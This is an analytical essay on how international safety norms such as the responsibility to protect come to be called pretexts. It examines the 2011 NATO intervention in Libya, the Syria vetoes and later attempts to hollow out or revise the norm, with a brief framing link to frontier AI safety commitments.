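# How International Safety Norms Come to Be Seen as Pretexts, and What This Means for Frontier AI

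## Norms, legitimacy and the charge of pretext

An international safety norm is a shared expectation that states or companies will prevent some serious harm, or let others check that they are doing so. Such norms cover mass killing, nuclear weapons and, more recently, the most capable AI models. A *pretext charge* is the accusation that someone is invoking a safety rule to serve another aim, such as regime change or commercial advantage. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without authorisation from the UN Security Council, and its members said they were protecting the Albanian population of Kosovo from atrocities. That June the Chinese government disputed this purpose, telling the Council that such interventions promote "hegemonism under the pretext of human rights" (cited in Goodman, 2006, *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*).

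This section covers how safety norms come to be seen as pretexts, whether the emerging rules for frontier AI face the same charge, and what kinds of rules stay accepted after a disputed use. Most of the evidence comes from two older bodies of rules, the *responsibility to protect* (R2P) and nuclear *safeguards*. R2P is the commitment UN members made in 2005 that each state must protect its people from mass atrocities, and that others may act collectively when a state manifestly fails to. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. *Frontier AI safety commitments* are pledges, agreements and proposed rules for limiting severe risks from the most capable AI models.

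### Why states follow rules that nobody can enforce

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a *norm* as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and most scholars of international relations use the word in this sense. A norm need not be law. *What Is . . . and Isn't . . . a Norm?* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, breaks the idea into a sense of "oughtness", a defined actor and a specific behaviour that others expect of that actor. People also have to share the expectation. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) complains that people in policy debates often use the word for instruments that are not norms. This matters for AI because a company's published safety pledge is only a promise until other companies and governments come to expect the same conduct of everyone in that position.

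A norm can be morally bad. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms once supported racial superiority and imperialism, because enough people thought the conduct proper. A norm can also exist while some actors violate it. Their example is the United States, which explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. It would not have needed to explain this if there were no emerging norm against the mines.

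*Legitimacy* here means the belief, among those a rule addresses, that the rule or the body applying it deserves their compliance. Philosophers also use the word for a moral standard that an authority can fail to meet whatever anyone believes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes the two senses. The charge of pretext targets the belief, which people can hold about an unjust rule or withhold from a just one. According to Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, the belief can come from a rule's content or from the procedure or source that produced it, so two governments may disagree about the legitimacy of the same text because only one of them helped write it.

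There is no world government to enforce these norms. Hurd distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule anyway: fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that the rule is legitimate. Fear works, but the enforcer has to keep watching because compliance falls when it stops, and each use of force breeds resentment that makes willing compliance less likely the next time. Self-interest works only while a state gains more from obeying the rule than from breaking it. Hurd concedes that a government's motives cannot be observed directly and that the three usually come mixed. The argument for taking legitimacy seriously is that states take some rules, above all respect for one another's sovereignty, so much for granted that neither fear nor self-interest explains their behaviour well.

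Safety rules depend on willing compliance more than most rules do. An inspector can count the drums of material a government declares, but finding undeclared ones is much easier when someone volunteers records, access and explanations. Without that help, the inspector depends on what another state's intelligence service chooses to share. Coalitions need votes, bases and money from governments that are not under threat themselves. Finnemore (2008) argues in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* that even the strongest state must legitimate its power to use it effectively, and that only others can grant this legitimacy.

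*Robustness* is how far states and companies still accept a norm, and still follow it, after someone has challenged it. Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, summarise four ways of gauging it:

- whether governments endorse the norm in treaties and public statements;
- how third parties react to violations;
- how widely actors comply;
- whether they have built the norm into their institutions.

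The responsibility to protect (R2P) is widely endorsed, but Fowler finds in *Strong Brand, Weak Norm* that UN resolutions citing it almost always mention only the state's own duty and leave out any international role. A violation need not weaken a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that the ban on torture may even grow stronger if the United States breaks it while claiming a valid exemption, or if other states condemn the breach. They see it as a sign of erosion when violations become widespread and nobody calls them violations any more.

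### An old accusation

Lawyers have worried about pretexts for about as long as they have defended rescue by force. In a 1625 treatise usually taken as the root of the doctrine of humanitarian intervention, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius accepted that a ruler might make war on another who oppressed his own people. He admitted that greedy rulers look for such excuses, but replied that a right does not vanish because evil men abuse it, and noted that pirates also sail the sea. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel objected that the doctrine "furnishes ambition with numberless pretexts".

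Goodman, who recounts this exchange, shows that many governments have since sided with Vattel. In about the five years before the article appeared, more than 133 states, with about 80 percent of the world's population, issued statements against legalising humanitarian intervention without Security Council approval. Concern about pretext wars extends beyond the likely targets. Goodman's notes cite studies of such concern in the United States and the Netherlands, and the British Foreign Office argued in the 1980s that the scope for abuse was a strong reason not to create such a right.

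Drawing on empirical studies of war, Goodman argues that the majority is wrong about the consequences, and that legalising such interventions should in important respects discourage wars with ulterior motives. So Grotius and Vattel disagree partly about an empirical question, which is whether a permissive rule produces more abuse than a prohibition that states sometimes break.

### Four situations behind one word

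People who say "pretext" may be describing any of four situations, and the remedies differ.

*Selective application* means enforcing a rule in some cases but not in similar ones. In December 1992 the Security Council authorised a military intervention in Somalia to get aid through to civilians. In April 1994, when extremists began the genocide in Rwanda that killed an estimated 500,000 Tutsi, it mounted nothing comparable. Fowler attributes the difference largely to what had happened in Somalia, where eighteen American servicemembers and hundreds of Somalis died in a failed raid in October 1993. The inconsistency was terrible, but it can be explained without supposing that anyone had hidden aims in Rwanda. Some selectivity is also built into any rule that permits rescue by force. Using force to rescue people from a permanent member of the Security Council would risk a general war, so the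 rule will be applied to weaker states even if everyone applying it is sincere.

*Bad-faith misuse* means that the enforcer has another goal and uses the norm as cover. In September 1938 Hitler justified his demands on Czechoslovakia by claiming that ethnic Germans there were mistreated and had a right to self-determination. Few people conclude from this that self-determination is a bad principle. Grotius likewise argued that a right remains valid when bad people abuse it, just as sailing remains legitimate although pirates do it.

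*Overextension* is when an enforcer starts sincerely but then exceeds its mandate. This can happen gradually. Protecting a town from shelling may require destroying the artillery, then its supply lines, then the headquarters that orders the shelling, until the operation becomes an attempt to bring down the government. Critics say NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya exceeded its mandate in this way.

An accusation of pretext is a *false accusation* when the enforcer has acted consistently, within its mandate and for its stated reason. Targets have an incentive to make such accusations. Hurd observes that many actors try to delegitimise international organisations in order to reduce their power. But a self-serving accuser can still be right. Omar al-Bashir had every reason to attack the International Criminal Court after it issued a warrant for his arrest in 2009, when he was president of Sudan,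 but his motive does not show whether the court was treating African states fairly.

### Telling them apart

| Situation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective application | Comparable cases, especially among the enforcers' allies, drew no response | The enforcers gave a reason for the difference and also respect it when it hurts them |
| Bad-faith misuse | Plans predate the supposed danger; pressure continues after the target complies | The enforcers stop when the danger ends, though the alleged aim is still unmet |
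| Overextension | Conduct departs from the text of the mandate at a point one can date | The text already allowed the step, or the enforcers went back for wider authority |
| False accusation | The accuser can name no comparable case and no step outside the mandate, and still objects when neutral parties take over | Governments with no stake in the dispute make the same complaint on specific grounds |

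Motive is the hardest of these to establish. Finnemore and Sikkink note that norms leave a long trail of public justification, but a government acting in bad faith will leave one too. Private records are better evidence of motive. Farrell (2013), in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, made this point with Finnemore about the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. They argued that the leaks endangered Washington less by revealing new information than by confirming, with documents, what the United States was doing and why.

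Motives are also usually mixed. India's 1971 war in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, helped to end mass killing there and split Pakistan, India's main rival, in two. The lawyers Thomas Franck and Nigel Rodley, whom Goodman quotes, feared that a law built on that precedent would let large states oppress small neighbours. Whether the war counts as humanitarian depends on the definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*, some definitions require rescue to be the only or main motive, while others give more weight to the effects.

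The European Court of Human Rights has had to settle a similar problem. Article 18 of the European Convention forbids governments to restrict rights for purposes other than those the Convention allows, and the court's *Guide on Article 18 of the Convention* covers both direct and circumstantial evidence of a hidden purpose. In 2017 the court adopted a test for cases where a government has both permitted and forbidden purposes (Strasbourg Observers, 2017). The judges ask which purpose was predominant, looking at all the circumstances as they evolve. The purpose of a continuing restriction may change, and the predominant one has to remain legitimate throughout. That requirement would suit a long inspection regime or a long air campaign, where an honest purpose at the start is weak evidence of the purpose months later. But no international tribunal routinely rules on why a coalition went to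 war, so each government judges for itself.

### Why a false charge can still do harm

Since legitimacy is a belief, a false accusation that people believe can reduce support for a rule as much as a true one. The evidence that would clear an enforcer is often secret because it consists of intelligence and private deliberation. Franck and Rodley wrote that when states had claimed humanitarian grounds in the past, there was mostly good reason to suspect that they had misdescribed the facts and, usually, their motives too. A government that knows this history can reasonably doubt the next such claim, even if that claim is honest.

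Hurd's account of coercion suggests how the damage could then compound. A state that suspects inspectors of spying limits their access, the inspectors report gaps, and the enforcing powers respond with threats, which look to the state like proof that its suspicion was right.

The charge may also do little for the people the norm is supposed to protect. *The limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* finds that accusations of hypocrisy do less to uphold principles than to refocus attention on the powerful state and its consistency. When people argue about whether Washington is sincere, they can easily stop discussing whether civilians are in danger.

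Still, someone who objects that a rescue is only a pretext often implies that a genuine rescue would be acceptable. *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2022) argues that even governments that reject a norm outright almost always give reasons, and that by giving them they help to fix what the norm means. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) separates a *dispute over application*, about whether a norm covers a given case or what it requires there, from a *dispute over validity*, about whether the norm should bind anyone at all. China's complaint about Kosovo could be either, since it can be read as an objection to NATO's conduct or to the whole idea of intervening for human rights.

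*Gatekeeping* tends to lead to the second kind of dispute from the start. It is the use of rules to decide who may possess or develop a technology, to the benefit of those who already have it. Such a rule favours the incumbents even when enforcers apply it evenly, sincerely and within its mandate, though it may also reduce a real danger. Dal Mastio and Panizza report research by Ann Towns and Bahar Rumelili on how norms rank states. Fixed standards that apply to everyone in a shared category tend to encourage compliance, whereas norms that divide states into different classes are more likely to provoke rejection. A state that a gatekeeping rule places in the lower class can object before anyone has abused the rule.

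## Libya in 2011: from protecting civilians to removing a government

The people who drafted the "responsibility to protect" (R2P) expected critics to call it a pretext and chose their words to counter that charge. NATO had claimed over Kosovo that a norm of "humanitarian intervention" was emerging, but most governments had rejected the claim. Still, Crisis Group's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2002) complained that a decade of crises, from Somalia to Kosovo, had produced no agreed rules for the next one. To propose such rules, Canada sponsored the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which introduced R2P in its 2001 report.

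### A duty in place of a right

Ramesh Thakur sat on the commission and drafted the relevant part of its report. He recalls in *The Responsibility to Protect at 15* (2016) that the commissioners avoided the phrase "humanitarian intervention", which many former colonies associated with exploitation and hypocrisy. A responsibility to protect falls first on every government, towards its own people, whereas a right to intervene is useful only to states strong enough to exercise it.

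The commissioners also proposed six tests for the use of force: just cause, right intention, proportionality, last resort, right authority and reasonable prospects of success (Tocci, 2014, *Europe, the United States and Global Human Rights Governance*). Under right intention, they wrote in their 2001 report that overthrowing a regime is not in itself a legitimate aim, although disabling its capacity to harm its own people may be essential. In 2011 NATO's critics in effect relied on the rule against overthrowing a regime, while NATO governments relied on the exception for disabling its capacity to do harm.

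Governments accepted a narrower commitment in 2005. In paragraph 138 of the World Summit Outcome, each state accepted the responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, states committed to using diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means to help protect populations in other countries. They also declared themselves prepared to act collectively, case by case and through the Security Council, if peaceful means prove inadequate and a government is manifestly failing to protect its people. In 2009 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon organized these commitments into three "pillars": the state's own duty, international help in meeting it, and collective action when the state fails. Even the third pillar begins with peaceful means and treats force as a last resort.

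Tocci attributes this version's wide acceptance to three changes. Its supporters presented R2P as supporting sovereignty, limited it to four named crimes instead of any large loss of life, and required the Council's consent for military action. The last change was the main protection against pretexts, because Russia and China could veto any operation they distrusted. But governments also left out the commission's tests, so they had no agreed standard for judging an operation once it was under way.

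### Nineteen days from sanctions to force

Protests broke out in Libya in mid-February 2011, and Muammar Gaddafi's government tried to put them down with violence. Within days it faced an armed rebellion that held Benghazi, the main city in the east. On 26 February the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1970. The resolution demanded an end to the violence, imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of selected individuals and restricted their travel, and referred Libya to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, but it did not authorise force.

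By mid-March the army had retaken several towns and was closing in on Benghazi, and Gaddafi threatened to hunt his opponents house by house. *R2P, Libya and International Politics as the Struggle for Competing Normative Architectures* (Thakur, 2011) calls this threat the decisive factor for many governments. The Arab League had already asked the Council for a no-fly zone. On 17 March ten members voted for Resolution 1973, including all three African members (Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa). Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained, and no member voted against.

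Paragraph 4 of Resolution 1973 authorised states to take "all necessary measures", the Council's usual phrase for military force, to protect civilians and populated areas "under threat of attack", including Benghazi. It ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form". The text neither permitted nor forbade removing the government. The resolution mentioned Libya's responsibility to protect its own population, but not anyone else's responsibility to protect Libyans. Fowler found the same pattern in UN resolutions generally.

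*The Impact of the Libya Intervention Debates on Norms of Protection* (Brockmeier et al., 2015) describes the Libya mandate as the first time the Security Council had explicitly authorized force against a functioning state to prevent imminent atrocities. The nearest precedents all differed from it. The Council never mandated the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, for instance, and Somalia in 1992 had no central government to object.

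Several Security Council members voiced doubts before the bombing began. According to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011), Russia's ambassador complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or "what the limits of the engagement would be". China had asked specific questions and got no answers. India thought the Council had "very little clear information". Brazil feared "causing more harm than good to the very same civilians". South Africa voted yes and hoped that states would implement the resolution in "letter and spirit".

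The American ambassador, Susan Rice, said the purpose was to protect Libyan civilians and that Libyans should decide their country's future. The plainest demand for a change of government came from Germany, even though it abstained. Its ambassador wanted to tell Gaddafi and his associates "that their time is over".

These speeches weaken the later complaint that NATO deceived the Council. Russia and China could see that the text had no clear limits but let it pass. China said it did so out of respect for the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union.

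### Where the critics draw the line

French, British and American forces began strikes on 19 March and stopped Gaddafi's army outside Benghazi. NATO took command of the whole operation at the end of the month. The rebels then pushed west while allied aircraft struck the government troops ahead of them, and fighting continued for months around Misrata, Brega and the western mountains. France airdropped weapons to rebels in those mountains. Britain, France and Qatar sent military advisers, and Qatar later acknowledged that it had also had hundreds of soldiers in Libya. Tripoli fell in late August. On 20 October, NATO aircraft struck a convoy carrying Gaddafi out of his home town of Sirte. Rebel fighters captured him nearby, and he died in their custody.

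The African Union had been trying to negotiate. Its plan called for a ceasefire, access for aid, protection of foreign workers and talks on political reform. Resolution 1973 took note of the African Union's mission. The bombing started just as the African presidents leading the mission planned to fly to Libya, and they could not get permission. They reached Tripoli on 10 April, where Gaddafi accepted the plan. The rebels in Benghazi rejected it the next day because it left him in power.

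A few days later Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The rebels had their own reasons to distrust Gaddafi, whose government had announced a ceasefire in March and kept attacking. But they also had little reason to bargain while NATO's air power supported them and three leading governments insisted that Gaddafi must go.

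Governments that objected to the campaign did not all object to the same thing.

| Step | Objection | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the resolution, 17 March | Brazil: it goes beyond the no-fly zone the Arab League requested | The League had also asked for safe areas in places exposed to shelling |
| First strikes, 19–20 March | Amr Moussa, head of the Arab League: this is more than a no-fly zone | Paragraph 4 authorised more than a no-fly zone |
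| Strikes on Gaddafi's compounds, from 20 March | South Africa: states are abusing the resolution for "political assassinations" | NATO was aiming at command centres, not at individuals |
| Air support for advancing rebels, from late March | Russia: the coalition is taking sides in a civil war | Government troops were still attacking towns elsewhere |
| Calls for Gaddafi to go, made before the bombing and renewed in the joint article of April | China: no regime change "under the guise of protecting civilians" | His departure was a political aim, separate from the military one |
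| French weapons for the rebels, by June | Russia: a crude violation of the arms embargo | Paragraph 4 applied "notwithstanding" the embargo |

The first two objections are weak, since anyone who read paragraph 4 of Resolution 1973 knew that it went further than a no-fly zone. The answer on weapons has some basis in the text, because the paragraph allowed states to take all necessary measures to protect civilians despite the arms embargo in Resolution 1970. The American government read this as permission to arm the rebels. But that reading holds only if arming one side of a war counts as protecting civilians, which was the point in dispute.

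India's ambassador to the UN, Hardeep Singh Puri, complained that NATO had become the Council's "armed wing", bent on overthrowing the government in Tripoli. India had abstained on the resolution, but South Africa, which had voted for it, made the same complaint, as did people who had spent a decade promoting R2P. Thakur welcomed Gaddafi's fall as a triumph for the doctrine, but wrote in the same article that NATO "rode roughshod" over its authorisation. On this reading, the Council had permitted force to stop a slaughter, but not to intervene in the civil war, change the regime or target Gaddafi. Brockmeier and colleagues find that parts of the European Union, advocacy groups and many academics ended up siding with governments that had always been suspicious of R2P. When neutral parties and supporters of a rule make the same specific complaint, the accusation is unlikely to be false, and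 overextension fits the record better here.

NATO governments based their reply on the words "under threat of attack", arguing that people in a town were under threat as long as Gaddafi's army could shell it. In April the allies set three conditions for stopping: an end to attacks on civilians, withdrawal of government forces to their bases, and free access for aid. None of these required Gaddafi to resign. He never met them, so nobody can say whether the allies would have stopped bombing if he had. If they had continued, the case for bad faith would be much stronger than it is.

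### Could Gaddafi have stayed and civilians been safe?

The critics' case holds only if the coalition could have protected civilians without removing the government. The UK House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee examined this question in its *Libya* inquiry, which reported in September 2016. The committee judged that the coalition had secured Benghazi in less than 24 hours, and that by the summer a limited intervention had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change. MaltaToday's *UK MPs place blame on Cameron's Libya intervention for country's 'collapse'* quotes its finding that the British government "failed to identify that the threat to civilians was overstated" and took parts of Gaddafi's rhetoric at face value. The committee noted that his troops had retaken other towns without massacring the inhabitants.

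Cameron had told MPs that Gaddafi was advancing on Benghazi and threatening to shoot people "like rats". In its reply to the report, the Foreign Office said that the Arab League had called for the intervention and the Security Council had authorised it. That is a good answer to the charge that Britain acted alone, but it does not explain why the campaign continued after Benghazi was safe.

The Foreign Affairs Committee had put this question to Lord Richards, who headed the British armed forces at the time. He denied having simply wanted to "call it quits" once Benghazi was secure. He said he had tried to build checkpoints into the campaign so that politics could "reassert itself". So someone at the top of the operation saw a stopping point short of Tripoli, but the fighting continued past it.

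The political scientist Alan Kuperman, whose estimates Thakur reports, calculated that the intervention made the war about six times longer and raised the death toll up to tenfold. His figures assume that without it, Gaddafi's army would have retaken Benghazi within days and the killing would mostly have stopped. The estimates would be very different if the army had instead taken revenge on the city's several hundred thousand people. The New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* describes the intervention as more preventive than reactive, because no massacre on the scale that would normally justify a rescue had yet taken place. That timing makes it hard to tell from the evidence whether the coalition was right to intervene.

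Northern Iraq is a partial precedent for protecting civilians without removing a government. After 1991 American, British and (for some years) French aircraft patrolled the Kurdish region while Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and the Kurds ran their own affairs until the invasion of 2003. Something similar might have worked for eastern Libya, where the rebels held continuous territory and an army advancing along the desert road was exposed to aircraft. It would have required years of patrols and perhaps divided the country. It would have done much less for Misrata, which government forces had surrounded, and next to nothing for people in towns like Zawiya that the army had already retaken. To protect everyone in Libya while Gaddafi stayed in power, the allies would have needed a settlement that he abided by.

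A limited rescue was probably possible in the east, but doubtful in the west. Thakur criticized NATO, but had written in 2003 that if defeating a regime is the only way to protect people, "then so be it". The allies never showed that defeating Gaddafi's regime was the only way, because they did not seriously try the alternative. They could have backed the African Union's plan in April, offered to suspend strikes if the army pulled back, and told the rebels that air support depended on their accepting a ceasefire too. Gaddafi might well have cheated, but the allies could then have gone back to the Security Council with proof, and the accusation of regime change would have been much harder to sustain.

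### A fault in R2P, or in all wars?

The political scientist Roland Paris thinks operations of this kind will draw the same accusations however well their commanders behave. He summarised the argument in *Is It Possible to Meet ‘The Responsibility to Protect’?* (The Washington Post, 2014), which sets out five "structural problems".

Governments claim an altruistic purpose but always have other motives too, and they need some self-interest to see the intervention through (*mixed motives*). Success is a massacre that did not happen, so defenders have to argue from an imagined alternative (the *counterfactual* problem), while the damage the intervention does is visible (*conspicuous harm*). Human Rights Watch counted at least 72 civilians killed by NATO's strikes in Libya, but nobody can know how many people would have died in Benghazi without the intervention. Once the immediate danger has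 passed, the intervening states need a way out, and the conditions for leaving safely are more demanding than the original goal, so the mission tends to grow (the *end-state* problem). And since outsiders will not intervene everywhere, each operation leads people to ask why they ignored other crises (*inconsistency*). Paris concludes that both using force and failing to use it will discredit R2P.

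Thakur replies that Paris presents dilemmas common to any modern use of force as a flaw specific to R2P. He asks how many large military actions of the last hundred years escaped major controversy. The commission hoped R2P would make protective action more likely and inconsistency less common, but never expected it to guarantee action or end inconsistency.

He is right about mixed motives, visible damage and inconsistency, which also occur in wars of self-defence and alliance. He is less convincing about the other two. In 1991 a coalition fought to expel Iraq from Kuwait. Anyone could check whether Iraqi troops had left, and when they had, the coalition stopped, leaving Saddam Hussein in power. A force sent to prevent a massacre has no comparable point at which its task is clearly finished. The danger lasts as long as the government is able and willing to kill, and outsiders can more easily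 destroy its ability to do so than verify that it no longer wants to. A rescue therefore tends to become regime change even when nobody planned it.

Thakur's reply also defends R2P less well than it seems to. R2P's drafters had told sceptical governments that it would differ from the old interventions. If it turns out to share the problems of every other war, those governments have lost their reason to trust it.

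### A mandate that only its users could end

The resolution required the intervening states to report back, though critics sometimes say they had no such duty. States using force under paragraph 4 had to notify the Secretary-General beforehand and inform him immediately of the measures they took. The Secretary-General had to report to the Council within seven days and every month after that.

The Council lacked a way to act on what it heard. Resolution 1973 set no end date for the use of force, although it gave the panel of experts who helped to monitor the sanctions a first term of one year, with an interim report due after 90 days. Paragraph 28 allowed the Council to review the measures at any time, "based on compliance by the Libyan authorities", so the stated ground for review was Gaddafi's conduct, not NATO's. The Council would have needed a new resolution to withdraw the authorisation,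 and France, Britain or the United States could have vetoed it.

In 2005 the veto had reassured Russia and China because either could stop an operation from starting. After 17 March the same rule meant that neither could stop the Libyan operation from continuing. South Africa and Nigeria, whose votes had helped the resolution reach the required nine, could not stop it either. A member that thought NATO had gone too far could object publicly or refuse its consent the next time. Brazil later proposed agreed criteria for using force and a monitoring or review mechanism, which Thakur (2012), in *MJIL Symposium*, describes as the dominant topic in UN debates about R2P that year.

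An expiry date would have required the allies to win nine Security Council votes and avoid a veto to continue. It would also have given Gaddafi a date to hold out for, which is one reason states planning a war do not propose expiry dates. On 27 October 2011, a week after Gaddafi's death, the Council voted unanimously to end the authorisation.

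## What happened to the responsibility to protect after Libya

In the autumn of 2011 the political scientist Thomas Weiss declared the responsibility to protect (R2P) "alive and well", while the American writer David Rieff published an article in the *New York Times* titled "R2P, RIP". Scholars still argue in these terms, partly because R2P looks healthy when they measure how often governments endorse it but much weaker when they measure what governments have done in its name.

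### Words, votes and force

Before 2011 the Security Council had used R2P language in only four resolutions. Over the next decade, it and the UN Human Rights Council each did so in dozens. Jennifer Welsh, a former UN special adviser on R2P, concluded in 2019 that the norm's validity "remains intact". But *Farewell the Responsibility to Protect?* (Gallagher 2025) accepts the critics' point that states citing R2P refer mainly to a government's duty to its own people. The Security Council can remind a government of this duty without committing itself to act.

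Support can also be measured by scoring the wording of speeches as positive or negative. Scherzinger (2022), in *Unbowed, unbent, unbroken?*, did this for Security Council debates and found that the overall level of affirmative language about R2P had stayed stable, though a few pivotal states changed their tone slightly after Libya. Of the 130 states and six organisations that invoked the norm, 65 percent were positive on balance. This is good evidence that the war did not turn governments against R2P as an idea. But a speaker can praise each state's duty to its own people and still oppose any outside action, and speeches do not show the views of governments that stay silent on R2P.

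The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on R2P by consensus in 2009. In 2021 it voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to put R2P on its formal agenda. Russia, China and Indonesia voted against. Gallagher cites the vote as a sign that the moral core is intact, since even hostile governments do not argue that genocide is acceptable or that nobody owes its victims anything. But the vote was about whether to keep discussing R2P. Indonesia said it supported the principle and objected only to a new standing agenda item, and the 115 governments in favor did not commit themselves to protecting anyone.

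The Council has authorised force much less often. On 30 March 2011, two weeks after the Libya resolution, it strengthened the mandate of its peacekeepers in Côte d'Ivoire, where Laurent Gbagbo was refusing to leave office after losing an election. UN and French helicopters then attacked his heavy weapons. Since that spring, the Council has not authorised force to protect civilians against the will of a functioning government.

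The Libyan war did not make the UN Security Council unwilling to authorise force to protect civilians. Brockmeier and colleagues point out that the Council afterwards issued more such mandates than ever before in so short a time, for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic, Mali and South Sudan. In Congo it even created a brigade with orders to attack armed groups. The governments of these countries had agreed to the missions, although South Sudan's did so grudgingly when the Council reinforced its mission there in 2016. The Council stopped authorising force against governments, but it had hardly ever done so before 2011, so this may be a return to normal.

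### Did Libya cause the vetoes on Syria?

On 4 October 2011, while NATO was still operating in Libya, the Security Council voted on its first draft resolution on Syria. The draft condemned the government's attacks on protesters and warned that the Council would consider further measures, but did not authorise force. Russia and China vetoed it, and Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. Russia's ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria apart from Libya, and complained that people were treating NATO's reading of the Libya mandate as a model for the future. Russia went on to veto more than a dozen drafts on Syria, often with China, during a war that killed several hundred thousand people.

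Russia and China had reasons unrelated to Libya for vetoing resolutions on Syria. Syria bought Russian weapons and hosted Russia's only naval facility on the Mediterranean. Years before the Libya intervention, both governments had also blocked criticism of how other governments treated their own people. They vetoed a draft resolution on Myanmar in January 2007 and another in July 2008 that would have imposed sanctions on Zimbabwe's leaders.

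A second draft, in February 2012, stated that nothing in it authorised force. India and South Africa, which had abstained in October, now voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it again. They could argue that it might still be used to force out Bashar al-Assad, because it endorsed an Arab League plan for him to hand power to his deputy, and the Libya resolution had not authorised a change of government either. But Russia later vetoed drafts that carried no such risk, including one in 2017 to extend an investigation into who had used chemical weapons and one in 2023 to keep an aid route from Turkey open. Resentment over Libya probably explains the abstentions of October 2011 better than it explains the vetoes.

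Western governments were also reluctant to fight in Syria. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, British MPs voted against joining air strikes, and within weeks Barack Obama postponed American strikes. Michael Ignatieff, who sat on the commission that devised R2P, thinks the Libyan war convinced politicians and voters that protecting foreign civilians was dangerous and would have consequences nobody could manage. Libya did have this effect, but the effect does not depend on the charge of pretext. Libya's collapse into fighting between militias would have discouraged another intervention even if every government had believed that NATO acted only to protect civilians.

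Brockmeier and colleagues write that the Libya controversy "exacerbated" the deadlock over Syria, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. The controversy gave Russia and China a better argument and, for a few months, more support from other states, but they would probably have cast the same vetoes without it.

### Brazil and China propose rules for rescuers

Two of the countries that had abstained, Brazil and China, also produced proposals for revising the norm. In September 2011 Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, told the General Assembly that people talked a great deal about the responsibility to protect but very little about responsibility *while* protecting. Brazil circulated a concept note on "responsibility while protecting" that November. The following year Ruan Zongze, a scholar at the Chinese foreign ministry's think tank, published a similar proposal called "responsible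 protection".

| Question | Brazil's note (2011) | Ruan's essay (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise force? | The Security Council or, exceptionally, the General Assembly | The Security Council |
| When? | After exhausting peaceful means | After exhausting diplomatic and political means |
| Within what limits? | Legal, operational and time limits; force must not do more harm than it is meant to prevent | Force must protect civilians, not a political party or armed group, and must not aim to overthrow a government |
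| Who checks? | The Council, through better procedures for monitoring how states interpret and carry out the mandate | The UN, through supervision, evaluation and accountability afterwards |

Ruan also wanted the intervening states to help rebuild the country. Both texts addressed the Council's inability to restrain the Libyan campaign once it had begun.

Western governments resisted Brazil's version, above all its demand that states work through the three pillars of R2P in strict chronological order. They objected that a government could complete a massacre while diplomats tried each peaceful option. The objection was fair, and Brazil conceded it early in 2012, explaining that it meant a logical order rather than a chronological one. The resistance to monitoring was harder to overcome, because the United States, Britain and France were the Council members most likely to carry out future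 operations and did not want others supervising their commanders.

Russia and China had little reason to save the idea. Each could already veto an operation it distrusted, and agreed criteria might have made the next one easier to justify. Governments that opposed any coercion under R2P did not want better rules for it. Elected members like South Africa had the strongest interest in monitoring but no means of imposing it. Brazil shelved the idea. Its Council term ended in 2011, and Antonio Patriota, the foreign minister who had promoted the idea, left office in 2013. China's government never formally tabled Ruan's essay, so other states had no Chinese proposal to adopt.

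The Council could have partly put the proposals into effect without a new doctrine, by writing an end date and a review procedure into any mandate for force against a government. It has not approved such a mandate since Libya, so nobody has tested whether those limits would have won back the sceptics.

### Did agreement empty the norm?

After this failure, Brazil became one of R2P's regular supporters but described the norm differently. This change is central to *Failure through Consensus Building* (Jarvis 2025), the most detailed recent account of R2P's decline. Jarvis analysed records and national statements from General Assembly meetings on R2P between 2009 and 2024, coding how rising powers, chiefly Brazil and China, framed the norm.

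According to this argument, governments disagreed bitterly after Libya about R2P's third pillar, collective action when a state fails to protect its people. Supporters who wanted to keep R2P alive sought agreement on prevention and development aid, where they expected the least resistance. Nobody had defined what counted as carrying out R2P, so governments could attach the name to programmes they already favoured. Outside pressure on an abusive government then began to look like a departure from the consensus. The norm lost force without anyone attacking it. *Hollowing* here means this kind of loss, in which a norm keeps its verbal support but can no longer commit governments to anything difficult.

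In the 2019 debate, Brazil asked for a clear line between prevention and response, and recommended mediation, negotiation and other non-coercive measures. It no longer mentioned "responsibility while protecting". By 2023 it linked R2P to more inclusive and tolerant societies. Jarvis sees this as strategic, because Brazil wants to speak for the Global South and has long used these debates to argue for a larger Security Council.

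China went further in 2019, calling prevention the key to R2P and urging all countries to prioritise development. This suited its government, which presents the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas investment programme, as a contribution to the UN's development goals. After Myanmar's army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of Rakhine State, China claimed to be meeting its commitment to prevent atrocities by supporting economic development there. In 2023 Turkey argued that R2P should take account of the fight against terrorist organisations, a label it applies to Kurdish forces it has fought in Syria.

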